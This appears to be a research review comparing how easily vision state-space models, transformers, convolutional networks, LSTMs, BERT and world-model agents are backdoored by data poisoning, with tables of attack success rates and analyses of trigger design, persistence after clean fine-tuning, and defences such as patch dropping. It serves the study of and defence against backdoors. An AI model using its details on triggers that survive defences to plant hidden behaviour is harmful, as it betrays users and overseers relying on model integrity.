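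The gap between Vim and MambaOut is harder to dismiss, because it is in the same direction on all three datasets. But when Lee and colleagues repeated a trigger in every patch of the picture, ASR was about 98% or higher on all four networks, so MambaOut's low ASR with the corner patch has to do with that kind of trigger and not with a general inability to learn backdoors. They also report a high ASR for the repeated trigger on Vim with only 0.3% of the training data poisoned.

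One possible explanation for the lower ASR is how far each layer carries information across the image. A gated convolution combines only nearby patches in each layer, while Vim's hidden state carries information across the whole sequence. Taking out the state-space part removes both selection and long-range communication, and the loss of either could explain the lower ASR. But ResNet18 also combines only neighbouring points in each layer and had the highest average ASR of all, so a network can be easy to poison even with short-range layers and no state-space part.

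A stricter test would replace only Vim's selective layers, first with state-space layers that have fixed dynamics and then with attention, and train every version on the same schedule. If ASR fell with fixed dynamics but not with attention, that would suggest input-dependent mixing is the cause. If ASR stayed high in every version, long-range communication of any kind would be the more likely explanation.

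### VMamba as the least susceptible network

Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra (2025), in *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared ResNets, ViT, MLP-mixer (which combines patches with fixed learned weights instead of attention) and VMamba, another state-space model for images, and called VMamba the least susceptible.

Much of the contradiction with Lee and colleagues comes from the different baselines the two groups used. Lee and colleagues called Vim more susceptible than a gated convolutional network, which Nagaonkar and colleagues did not test. Both groups found that their state-space model had a lower ASR than the ResNets in most tests. They differ mainly on how state-space models compare with transformers, where Lee and colleagues' results were inconsistent.

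VMamba's first place is also less clear in the detailed figures than in the summary. Nagaonkar and colleagues tested their own whole-image attack at three strengths on ImageNet pictures. VMamba had a higher ASR than MLP-mixer at the lowest strength (40.0% against 38.8%) and at the middle strength (49.2% against 40.0%). It had the lowest ASR of all the networks only at the highest strength, where its ASR was 40.0% and every other network's was above 78%.

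These results seem quite noisy. ASR rose with attack strength for every network except VMamba, whose ASR rose and then fell back to where it started. The unpoisoned ViT's reported accuracy was 77.8%, 73.9% and 85.7% in the three settings, although attack strength can't affect a model that wasn't trained on poisoned images. Since that baseline varied by about 12 points for reasons unrelated to poisoning, a difference of a few points between two architectures means little. All three settings also used the same pair of classes, with the attacker trying to get warplanes classified as speedboats, so the ranking may partly reflect how each network represents those two classes.

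The poisoning still lowered VMamba's accuracy on clean images, from 87–90% to about 75%, while ViT's fell by one to ten points. An owner who checked accuracy would have had a reason to suspect the VMamba models.

Other state-space networks scored higher than VMamba. In another test, Nagaonkar and colleagues tried to make models classify pictures from three classes as speedboats. ASR was 58% on VMamba, 60% on MLP-mixer, 71% on ViT, 76% on Efficient VMamba and 78% on Mamba-in-Mamba. Two of the three state-space models were therefore more susceptible than the transformer, and ASR varied more among those three models (20 points) than between VMamba and ViT (13 points).

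The order changed again on recordings of kitchen sounds. With a simple local trigger, ASR ranged from 28.5% on Mamba-in-Mamba to 94.5% on MLP-mixer, which had been among the least susceptible networks on pictures. VMamba was more susceptible than ResNet18, at 70% compared with 61%. With the attack that Nagaonkar and colleagues designed, the seven networks differed little, with ASRs between 90% and 96%.

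### Attention replaced by fixed weights

*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) compares seven networks on ImageNet under three attacks: a visible patch with false labels, a clean-label attack that keeps the patch hidden until the model is in use, and a warping attack called WaNet. It averages the results for each attack over ten pairs of classes, so the figures depend less on the choice of pair. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

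| Model | Visible patch | Hidden patch | Warping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolution) | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 (convolution) | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| ResNet50 (convolution) | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Base (attention) | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT (attention) | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| PatchConv (convolution, then attention) | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
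| ResMLP (fixed mixing weights) | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

Subramanya and colleagues describe ViT as the least robust of these networks and ResMLP as the most robust. ResMLP was the most robust on average, but CaiT, a deeper relative of ViT, did slightly worse than ViT. ResMLP's advantage also depends on the patch attacks, since VGG16 and ResNet18 both had lower attack success rates than ResMLP against warping.

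The models' ability explains less of the variation in ASR here than it might in Lee and colleagues' experiments. CaiT and PatchConv had almost the same clean accuracy, about 82%, but their average ASR differed by 20 percentage points. ResMLP was slightly more accurate than ResNet50 but had a lower ASR in every attack.

To isolate the effect of attention, Subramanya and colleagues replaced only the attention layers of a small ViT with ResMLP's mixing layers. They trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet. The average ASR fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, and it fell for each of the three attacks. Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%, so part of the drop in ASR may come from the model being weaker. The altered ViT was still 11 points more susceptible than ResMLP, and that gap must come from something other than the mixing layers.

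They suggest that the drop comes from how patches influence each other. In ResMLP, the weights that control this influence are fixed after training. In a transformer, these weights depend on the picture, so a few tokens that contain the trigger can take a large share of the attention and dominate the result. This explanation fits the softmax calculation for a trigger among filler tokens.

Selective state, like attention, depends on the input, so ASR could fall from Vim to MambaOut and from attention to fixed weights for the same reason, which is that layers whose mixing depends on the input let a small trigger gain more influence. This explanation rests on two comparisons in which other things changed too, and it doesn't explain why ResNet18 did so badly in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

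Subramanya and colleagues also measured something narrower than general susceptibility to poisoning. They froze each pretrained network and trained only its final layer on the poisoned data. The rest of the network could not learn to recognise the trigger, so the attack could work only to the extent that existing features already responded to it. The poisoning rate was 0.05%, but all 600 poisoned images were added to the attacker's class, which had about 1,200 images of its own, so about a third of the examples with that label were poisoned.

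### Patch triggers and blended triggers

Whether transformers are more or less susceptible than convolutional networks depends heavily on the trigger. In *You Are Catching My Attention*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two ResNets and two sizes of DeiT for one pass over ImageNet with 10% of the pictures poisoned. They compared two triggers, a plain square and a second image blended over the whole picture. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

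| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square that covers exactly one patch | 91.5 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Same square, lying across four patches | 92.4 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Faint blend | 94.8 | 94.7 | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| Blend at twice the strength in training | 99.2 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 |

Moving the square out of line with the patch grid lowered ASR by five points on the smaller DeiT and by two on the larger one. It made no such difference to the ResNets, which don't divide images into patches. The effect is small, but it is good evidence that trigger and architecture interact, because only the square's position relative to the grid changed. Yuan and colleagues also found that a square covering a whole patch attracted much more of the model's attention than a misaligned square or a blend did.

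The gap for the faint blend is much larger, at more than 70 points in the transformers' favour. It nearly closed when Yuan and colleagues doubled the strength of the blend in training, so DeiT evidently can learn a whole-image trigger but needs a stronger signal, at least within one pass. The test is also unusual because they blended the trigger in much more strongly at test time than in training, where it was barely visible.

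The ResNets lost clean accuracy when they learned the faint blend. ResNet-18 fell from 69.1% to 58.7% and ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 69.2%, while both DeiT models lost less than one point. A careful owner would probably have noticed the ResNets' losses, so the high ASR overstates how well the attack would have worked in practice.

The choice of attacks can decide which architecture ranks as more susceptible. Averaged over the aligned square and the faint blend, ResNet-50 scores 94.4% and DeiT-S scores 59.0%. If the stronger blend replaces the faint one, the averages are 97.0% and 95.6%. On the aligned square alone, DeiT-S is more susceptible. When an experimenter reports only an average over attacks, readers can't see how the ranking depends on which attacks were included.

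Attackers can also fit the patch to the transformer. Yuan and colleagues optimised a patch to draw as much attention as possible, and its ASR was 100% on all six transformers tested. The plain square had already exceeded 96% on the two of these it was also tested on, so the gain at 10% poison was small. *PASTA* (2026) repeats the finding that patch triggers work better than blended ones on vision transformers. It also notes that earlier studies of attacks on convolutional networks and transformers had not examined how success depends on where the trigger appears in the image at test time. A ranking based on a trigger in one corner might therefore change if the trigger were moved.

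### Why the rankings disagree

The results conflict most on whether convolutional networks or transformers are easier to poison. Lee and colleagues found that ResNet18's average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 29 points above DeiT's, but Subramanya and colleagues found that ViT-Base's was 16 points above ResNet18's. The mix of triggers probably explains part of this difference, since two of the three attacks that Subramanya and colleagues used rely on a patch, and transformers seem slightly more sensitive to patch triggers. It can't explain all of it, because ViT-Base also had a higher ASR than either ResNet under the warping attack.

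Training probably explains more of the variation than architecture does. Several groups used the warping attack on vision transformers, which allows a rough check. Lee and colleagues trained DeiT from scratch on CIFAR-10 and got an ASR of about 27%. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, fine-tuned a DeiT pretrained on a much larger image set on poisoned CIFAR-10 and got 99.99%. The attack, dataset and type of network were the same, yet the results are 73 points apart. The two groups may have used different amounts of poison or different attack settings, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. The difference is still larger than any gap between the average scores of two architectures in these studies.

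Pretraining matters especially for transformers because they have few built-in assumptions about images and learn poorly from small datasets. Doan and colleagues avoided training large ones from scratch for this reason. Their pretrained DeiT had a clean accuracy of about 98% on CIFAR-10, higher than any network in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A DeiT trained from scratch on 50,000 small images learns everything poorly, including subtle triggers, and ResNet18 doesn't have the same problem. DeiT's low averages on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due more to a lack of training data than to attention.

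When Doan and colleagues used pretrained networks and poisoned up to almost 10% of the data, the differences between architectures almost disappeared. The warping attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on two transformers and three convolutional networks, across three datasets. With a visible patch on CIFAR-10, the success rates for all five networks were between 97.0% and 98.5%. The gap was wider on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the rate was 88.6% for VGG11 and 98.0% for ViT, but VGG11 was also by far the least accurate of the five on clean pictures, at 62% against ViT's 86%. When success rates are this close to 100%, we can't tell which network would have learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Separating the architectures requires weaker poison, but noise, training schedule and choice of trigger also affect the result most when the poison is weak.

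The groups also measured somewhat different things. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer, which tests whether a pretrained network already detects the trigger. Lee and colleagues trained DeiT from scratch on CIFAR-10, so that result reflects how readily it learns to detect the trigger. A transformer could easily do badly on the first test and well on the second, so the two rankings could both be right.

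Fine-tuning a pretrained network is closer to what most developers do than training from scratch, so the results of Doan and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues are more relevant to them. Those results give little reason to choose one architecture over another for protection against a strong trigger. Neither group tested a state-space model. The comparison that would matter most for Mamba is between pretrained models given the same fine-tuning and small amounts of poison, and the only evidence for it is the uneven ImageNet results for Vim and MambaOut and the noisy results for VMamba.

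### Dropping and shuffling patches

ViT reads a picture as patches, so Doan and colleagues tested trained models by removing some of the patches at random, or shuffling them, and measuring the change in ASR. With a patch trigger, ViT's ASR fell considerably after they dropped only a small part of the picture, while its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fell only slightly even when they removed almost half. Convolutional networks lost clean accuracy quickly, but the backdoor held up better, and in several experiments ASR even rose as more of the picture disappeared.

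With whole-image triggers, however, dropping patches produced no consistent difference between ViT and the convolutional networks. Shuffling the patches greatly reduced ViT's clean accuracy but barely lowered its attack success rate, because the model still recognised the trigger when its pieces were out of order. Doan and colleagues used both patterns to build a defence that checks how often the model's prediction for the same image changes over repeated trials.

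Lee and colleagues found that dropping or shuffling patches also weakened backdoors in Vim, so they designed the trigger that recurs in every patch. If a defender drops half of an image's 196 patches at random, a trigger in only one patch disappears half the time, while a trigger in every patch still has 98 copies left. Shuffling has no effect on the repeated trigger because every position holds the same pattern.

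A transformer's attention can also help a defender find the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues used it to map the regions that most influenced the prediction, covered the most influential one and ran the model again. With the hidden-patch attack, this cut ViT-Base's ASR from 61.4% to 16.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. On ResNet50, where they made the map with a standard method for convolutional networks, ASR rose from 34.8% to 37.2% and clean accuracy fell by ten points. ViT-Base, which had been easier to poison than ResNet50, therefore had the lower ASR once the defence was applied. Also dropping the most influential tokens during training reduced ViT-Base's ASR to 8.0%.

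The defence did much less against the warping attack, where it lowered ViT-Base's ASR only from 41.8% to 36.0%. Covering a random region instead of the one chosen by the attention map lowered ASR to 39.6%, so the map helped little when the trigger had no single location. A trigger repeated in every patch would presumably defeat the defence in the same way.

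## Poisoned text classifiers and agents with recurrent memory

Early research on backdoors in text models often used LSTMs, then a standard choice for classifying text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted the same sentence at random positions in negative film reviews, relabelled those reviews as positive and mixed them into a training set of 10,000. They trained a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads each text forwards and backwards, to tell positive from negative reviews. With 100 poisoned reviews, a poisoning rate of 1%, ASR averaged 95.5% over five runs.

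That figure holds only for a trigger of 15 words. ASR was 90.3% with ten words and 82.0% with five. At a poisoning rate of 2%, it was above 96% for all three lengths, and at 0.5% it ranged from 57.5% to 78.4%. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 84.5%. A classifier with that accuracy probably labels about 15% of negative reviews as positive even without a backdoor, so the lower ASR figures somewhat overstate the poison's effect.

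The trigger could be anywhere in a review of up to 500 words, and the network classifies from its final hidden state, so it had to retain the trigger until it finished reading. But a BiLSTM reads the text both forwards and backwards, so the trigger is never more than about 250 words from the end of one of the two readings. A language model that generates text lacks this advantage because it reads in only one direction.

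### The same poison in a BiLSTM and in BERT

BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a particular task. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT and a BiLSTM with three triggers: a few rare words, a fixed sentence, and an unusual grammatical structure, which they created by rewriting the poisoned texts. The poisoning rate was 20% for both networks. For a further set of BERT models, they raised the rate to 30% and then fine-tuned the models again on clean data.

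The datasets were SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), OLID (posts labelled offensive or not) and AG's News (news articles on four topics). Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Trigger | BiLSTM | BERT | BERT after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | No poison | – / 79.0 | – / 92.2 | – / 92.2 |
| SST-2 | Rare words | 94.1 / 76.9 | 100 / 90.9 | 99.9 / 91.5 |
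| SST-2 | Sentence | 98.8 / 78.6 | 100 / 90.8 | 99.7 / 91.7 |
| SST-2 | Grammar | 93.1 / 76.7 | 98.2 / 90.9 | 91.5 / 91.6 |
| OLID | No poison | – / 77.7 | – / 82.9 | – / 82.9 |
| OLID | Rare words | 98.2 / 77.8 | 100 / 82.0 | 99.4 / 81.7 |
| OLID | Sentence | 99.8 / 77.2 | 100 / 82.9 | 100 / 82.6 |
| OLID | Grammar | 98.4 / 78.0 | 99.2 / 82.5 | 99.0 / 81.3 |
| AG's News | No poison | – / 90.2 | – / 94.5 | – / 94.5 |
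| AG's News | Rare words | 96.0 / 90.4 | 100 / 94.0 | 94.2 / 94.2 |
| AG's News | Sentence | 100 / 88.3 | 100 / 94.3 | 99.9 / 94.4 |
| AG's News | Grammar | 98.5 / 89.3 | 99.9 / 94.1 | 99.5 / 94.3 |

Before clean fine-tuning, BERT had the higher ASR in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth. The largest gap was only six points, because Qi and colleagues chose the poisoning rates to make ASR as high as possible. A 20% poisoning rate is almost 1,400 sentences even in the smallest dataset, while Dai and Chen needed only 100 reviews. This comparison therefore has the same ceiling problem as the comparison of heavily poisoned image networks.

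Clean fine-tuning barely weakened most of BERT's backdoors. The largest drop was for the grammatical trigger on SST-2, from 98.2% to 91.5%. That would be a persistence of about 0.93, but the figure is approximate because the two sets of BERT models had different poisoning rates. Qi and colleagues didn't fine-tune the BiLSTM again, so their results don't show whether its backdoors would have lasted as well as BERT's.

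They attribute BERT's higher ASR on the grammatical trigger to its better grasp of grammar. To test this, they froze the poisoned models and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise the rewritten sentences. Its accuracy was 78.4% with the BiLSTM, 96.6% with BERT and 93.2% with BERT after clean fine-tuning. They conclude that more powerful models may be more susceptible to backdoors. But higher accuracy on this test didn't always come with a higher ASR. On SST-2, the BiLSTM had a slightly higher ASR than the fine-tuned BERT (93.1% against 91.5%), although its classifier was about 15 points less accurate.

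The BiLSTM's backdoor may also require a less exact match to its trigger. Qi and colleagues applied a filter that deletes out-of-place words from a text before the classifier receives it. With the sentence trigger, the BiLSTM's ASR after filtering was 86.5%, 74.6% and 66.7% on the three datasets, while BERT's was 81.3%, 58.7% and 36.6%. The filter presumably left much the same fragments of the trigger for both networks, so the BiLSTM's backdoor seems to have needed less of the sentence to activate. The BiLSTM's lower clean accuracy could explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all 30 points on AG's News. With the rare-word trigger, however, BERT kept the higher ASR on two of the three datasets.

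### How much pretraining could explain

Unlike the BiLSTM, BERT had already learned a great deal about language before it was poisoned. Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, found a much larger gap between networks that differed in the same way. They trained a small LSTM from scratch and fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT but pretrained for longer. The trigger was a sentence praising a male actor, which they added to reviews they labelled negative.

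On single sentences from film reviews, the LSTM's attack success rate (ASR) was zero at every poisoning rate from 1% to 15%, while both transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, reached 100% ASR with 1% poisoning. On full-length reviews, all three networks reached 100% ASR with 3% poisoning. With 1% poisoning, BERT reached 100% but RoBERTa and the LSTM stayed at zero, so the two transformers differed as much as BERT and the LSTM did.

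Such all-or-nothing results need some caution. Nearly all the success rates in the paper are multiples of 1/33, which suggests a test set of only 33 triggered reviews. In a test that small, a backdoor that works 95% of the time would still score 100% almost one time in five. The LSTM's zeros are also odd, because its clean accuracy on the single sentences was 79%, so it should have mislabelled about seven of 33 positive reviews without any backdoor. The likely reason is that praise for an actor pushes the prediction towards "positive", against the label that the attacker wants. The LSTM would then have had to unlearn the sentence's ordinary meaning before the backdoor could work.

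The failure on single sentences can't be a general property of recurrent networks. Qi and colleagues' BiLSTM reached an ASR of 93% to 99% on sentences from the same collection, although with 20% poison and different triggers. The trigger word also mattered more for the LSTM than for the transformers. At 5% poison on the full-length reviews, the LSTM's backdoor failed almost completely when the praise used an adjective common in the dataset, but reached 100% ASR with any of three rarer adjectives. BERT and RoBERTa reached 100% with all four.

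Pretraining may explain this difference. A pretrained model already distinguishes a phrase from similar ones, so fine-tuning only has to attach a new label to it. A network trained from scratch must learn both the phrase and the label from the poisoned examples. Yavuz and Gursoy's tests with altered triggers fit this explanation. When they paraphrased the triggered full-length reviews, the LSTM's ASR stayed at 100% at poisoning rates of 3% and above, but BERT's was between 5% and 13%. Apparently, the LSTM had learned a broader association than BERT, which had learned something close to the exact wording.

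Size is another possible explanation, since BERT has 110 million parameters and the LSTM layer had 32 units. *T-Miner* (2021), a paper about a detection method, provides a little evidence on what happens without BERT's pretraining. It describes backdoored LSTMs, BiLSTMs and a small transformer, with 40 or more poisoned models for each task. At a poisoning rate of 10%, average ASR was between 97.8% and 99.6% on the three LSTM tasks, and 99.8% for both the BiLSTM and the transformer. There was almost no gap between the recurrent networks and the transformer, as expected if pretraining caused the earlier gap. But each task had its own dataset, and the experimenters had raised the poisoning rate until ASR was close to 100%.

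A better test would be to train a small transformer and an LSTM of equal size from scratch on the same reviews, pretrain a second pair on the same text, and poison all four with 10 to 500 examples. If the gap appeared only between the pretrained networks and those trained from scratch, architecture would not be the cause. Without such a test, the higher ASR of BERT and RoBERTa is weak evidence that attention makes a text model easier to poison.

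### An LSTM agent that changes its destination

A text classifier makes one decision after reading its whole input, whereas an agent makes many, and what it observes early can affect what it does much later. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM agent that could observe only the squares next to its own to cross a grid with holes in it. The user wants the agent to reach the top right corner, but the backdoor is meant to send it to the top left if the trigger appears in its view for a single time step and never again.

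The attacker in this experiment controls all of the training. Yang and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching the user's corner until the trigger appeared, and for reaching the attacker's corner afterwards. They trained it on a grid of 17 by 17 squares and tested it on other grids. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 trials in which the agent reached the correct corner.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
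|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

The backdoor worked badly on the smallest grid, perhaps because the LSTM's memory had not yet settled when the trigger appeared. On the largest grid, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, but the agent became less reliable without the trigger. The agent could clearly still cross a grid of that size, so it probably failed by heading for the attacker's corner when no trigger had appeared. Yang and colleagues confirmed one such case on an empty 23-by-23 grid, where an ordinary sequence of observations set off the backdoor. An owner who tested the agent on large grids would have noticed that it was less reliable.

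Yang and colleagues recorded the LSTM's internal values in 350 runs with the trigger and 350 without, to find out where the agent stores its destination. Some values spiked when the trigger appeared and soon returned to normal, while others hardly changed. A few moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time, but only in the backdoored agent.

They then changed some of these lasting values by hand while the agent was moving. The agent still avoided the holes, but it switched to the other corner. The edits could send an agent that had never encountered the trigger to the attacker's corner, and bring a triggered agent back to the user's. This is better evidence than the recordings alone, because a value could shift after the trigger without affecting where the agent goes. However, Yang and colleagues don't give a success rate for the edits, and a clean agent might also need lasting values,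 for example to remember that it is halfway through a detour.

An LSTM is well suited to storing this kind of switch, because its gates depend on its own previous output and can keep renewing a stored value. A Mamba layer's gates don't depend on its previous output, so the layer can slow a value's decay, as in the retention calculation, but can't renew the value. The finding may therefore not apply to Mamba agents.

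### World models after the trigger disappears

Agents with a learned world model predict the results of different actions and use those predictions to decide what to do. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three such agents for simulated robots. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer keep a recurrent hidden state, while TD-MPC2 makes a new plan at each step from a short window of recent observations.

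The trigger is an object that appears in the robot's view halfway through an episode and stays there for 16% of the episode. The attacker supplies the world model but doesn't change the part that chooses actions. Huang and colleagues measure error as the distance between the robot's action and the one the attacker wants, so an error of zero means the attacker has full control. The table gives this error while the object is visible and over an equally long period afterwards. The last column gives the unpoisoned system's error in that later period.

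| System | Benchmark | Object visible | After it disappears | Unpoisoned, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | DeepMind Control | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.961 |
| DreamerV3 | MetaWorld | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.889 |
| DreamerV3 | RoboDesk | 0.322 | 0.305 | 1.154 |
| R2-Dreamer | DeepMind Control | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.945 |
| R2-Dreamer | MetaWorld | 0.306 | 0.250 | 0.933 |
| R2-Dreamer | RoboDesk | 0.319 | 0.379 | 1.165 |
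| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 0.217 | 0.866 | 0.880 |
| TD-MPC2 | MetaWorld | 0.423 | 0.702 | 0.775 |
| TD-MPC2 | RoboDesk | 0.094 | 0.981 | 1.029 |

Both recurrent systems kept taking the attacker's action after the object had gone, while TD-MPC2 returned almost to normal. TD-MPC2 had still learned the backdoor. On one task, its performance fell by about 18% when the object appeared briefly and by 99.8% when the object stayed in view throughout.

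In the recurrent systems, the influence faded on some tasks and not on others. Huang and colleagues tracked DreamerV3 on four tasks, where a score of 1 meant an action was exactly in the attacker's direction. On two tasks, the score averaged 0.948 and 1.000 over the rest of the episode. On the other two, it declined gradually, averaging 0.732 and 0.704.

This persistence came not only from recurrence but also from a training term in the attack that rewarded the attacker's action in the steps after the object disappeared. Without that term, DreamerV3's later error on one task rose from 0.008 to 0.799, not far below the unpoisoned system's 0.927. On another task it rose from 0.269 to 0.609, compared with 0.888 for the unpoisoned system, so a moderate influence remained. The term covered eight steps for the recurrent systems and two for TD-MPC2, which may have widened the gap between them.

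Recurrence still seems to have mattered. On the task where the score averaged 0.948, the episode had roughly 170 steps left after the object disappeared, about 20 times as many as the attacker had trained for. The obvious explanation is that the hidden state preserved the object's influence, but the robot's movements could also have sustained it by taking the robot into positions where the world model continued to favour the same action. Resetting the hidden state just after the object disappeared would distinguish between these explanations.

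The lasting influence was also easier to weaken than the immediate response. When Huang and colleagues removed 15% of DreamerV3's features and retrained it on clean data, the error after the object disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.534. The error while the object was visible rose only from 0.018 to 0.026, so the backdoor itself survived.

### Old triggers in a transformer's context

In a recurrent agent, a trigger can still affect behaviour after it disappears from the input. A transformer can behave the same way as long as the old observation remains in its context. If Yang and colleagues had used a transformer with the whole journey in context, it could have attended to the step with the trigger each time it chose a move. Recurrence therefore gives the attacker no new ability when the whole text or episode fits in the context.

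The difference appears when the input outgrows the context. A transformer then loses direct access to the trigger, much as TD-MPC2 did, while a recurrent state has no fixed cut-off. But the trigger can still affect a transformer indirectly. If each layer attends only to the last 1,000 tokens, one layer can copy information forward for the next to copy further, so 30 layers could in principle carry it almost 30,000 tokens. A transformer agent can also preserve a trigger's effect in what it writes. If the trigger leads it to put a harmful step into a plan, it may carry out that step when it later rereads the plan, long after the trigger has left its context.

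In both agent studies, the attacker controlled training and deliberately built in the delayed behaviour, so the studies don't show that ordinary data poisoning would produce it. They do show that a defender might have to look in different places for different architectures. Someone investigating strange behaviour in a transformer can find the trigger in its context if it is still there. A recurrent agent may hold only numbers in its hidden state, so the investigator needs either a separate log of past inputs or a method that reads the state, as Backdoor Keyword Identification does for LSTM classifiers.

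## Attacks designed for state-space models

Several research groups have designed attacks specifically for state-space models. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but not that other architectures are safer. Suppose an attack tuned to Mamba succeeds 99% of the time, while a generic attack on a transformer succeeds 60% of the time. The tuning may explain some or all of the gap. Researchers can tune attacks to transformers too, as Yuan and colleagues did with their attention-seeking patch. To find out whether a weakness is specific to one architecture, researchers have to run the attack on others too, tuning it to each with equal care.

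The attackers in this work also have different powers from someone who contributes training data. Depending on the study, they control the whole training process, rewrite the model's code or insert text into a prompt.

### Fading triggers in Vision Mamba

*BadViM* starts from the claim that ordinary triggers work poorly on Vim because its memory of any single patch fades. The argument resembles the retention calculation for text. After the last of N patches, what patch i wrote into the hidden state has shrunk to

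(what patch i wrote) × Ā_(i+1) × Ā_(i+2) × … × Ā_N

where each factor is between 0 and 1. A trigger in one patch shrinks at every later step, while a trigger spread over the whole picture enters the state again with each new patch.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. If every factor is 0.95, a trigger of strength 1 in a patch with 100 more after it shrinks to about 0.006 by the end. Spreading the trigger over all 196 patches at one-fourteenth of the strength keeps its total energy (the sum of the squared strengths) the same. If every patch pushes the state in the same direction, about 1.4 is then left at the end, some 240 times as much.

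*BadViM* uses a trigger of this spread-out kind, faint noise over the whole picture at the spatial frequencies that most affect the network's predictions. An extra term in the training loss pulls the final hidden state of each triggered picture towards the average state of the attacker's class. The attacker must therefore control the training procedure as well as the data. The table gives results in percent at a poisoning rate of 10%, with clean accuracy before and after the attack.

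| Network | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet subset, ASR | ImageNet subset, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim | 99.8 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 99.9 | 78.7 → 78.6 |
| VMamba | 99.5 | 86.7 → 86.1 | 100.0 | 81.8 → 81.2 |
| MambaOut | 98.0 | 88.1 → 87.5 | 98.9 | 83.5 → 82.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 95.1 → 95.0 | 99.8 | 78.5 → 78.2 |

The attack clearly works on Vim, but it works just as well on ResNet-18, which has no hidden state, and almost as well on MambaOut. The results therefore don't support the paper's argument that Vim is vulnerable because it concentrates everything in a single hidden state. An attacker who controls training can pull the final features of any network towards a chosen class.

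Lee and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for the claim that isolated patches fade badly in Vim. Their ordinary corner patch reached an ASR of 99.2% with 2% of the training images poisoned, which it could hardly have done if the claim were true. Blending a second image over the whole picture reached only 86.4%, but with 1% of the images poisoned, so the comparison isn't exact.

*BadViM* doesn't test an isolated patch on Vim. It cites Nagaonkar and colleagues for the claim that ordinary attacks have limited effect, but they tested VMamba and two related networks, not Vim. In *BadScan*, Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2024) tried three ordinary poisoning attacks on VMamba before presenting their own. They measured accuracy on triggered images, so a larger drop means a more effective attack. On ImageNet, a patch lowered accuracy from 66% to 50%, a reflection over the picture from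 66% to 55%, and a warping attack from 67% to 59%. If isolated triggers fade, the patch should have been the weakest of the three, but it did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, the reflection did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 95% to 51%, compared with 93% to 67% for the patch and 93% to 87% for warping. The triggers weren't matched for strength, so these results don't rule out fading, but they give it little support.

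A patch might not fade, for three reasons. The network computes its decay factors from the input, and poisoned training can adjust that computation to preserve the trigger. A corner patch is among the first or last 14 of the 196 tokens, so it comes near the end of one of Vim's two readings. Finally, the equation describes only one layer, and a deep network can copy information about the trigger to other patches before the trigger fades.

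*BadViM* also reports that its trigger survives common defences. ASR stayed at 99.1% after random patches were dropped, 99.9% after shuffling and 98.5% after JPEG compression. The paper presents this as an improvement on Lee and colleagues' trigger that repeats in every patch. It lists that trigger's ASR as 94.1% after dropping and 93.1% after shuffling. But those two figures match, to the second decimal, the ones Lee and colleagues reported for ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, while *BadViM* used a subset of 100. The difference of a few points may therefore come from the dataset.

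The same defences worked much better against Lee and colleagues' other triggers. Dropping a fifth of the patches cut the corner patch's ASR from 99.2% to 38.8% and the blended image's from 86.4% to 36.6%. The blended image covers the whole picture, so spreading a trigger out is evidently not enough to protect it. The blended image presumably did worse than the repeated trigger because each patch held only a fragment of it rather than a complete copy.

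### A backdoor in the model's code

VMamba reads the patches of a picture along four routes. The BadScan attack, by Deshmukh and colleagues, adds a branch to the network's code that looks for a faint mark in two fixed places. If the mark is there, the network instead reads a scrambled selection of patches, with some repeated, combined or left out. On ImageNet, the altered VMamba was right on 93% of clean images and 6% of triggered ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 94% and 15%. The attack had similar results on Efficient VMamba, Mamba-in-Mamba and a Mamba network for sound recordings.

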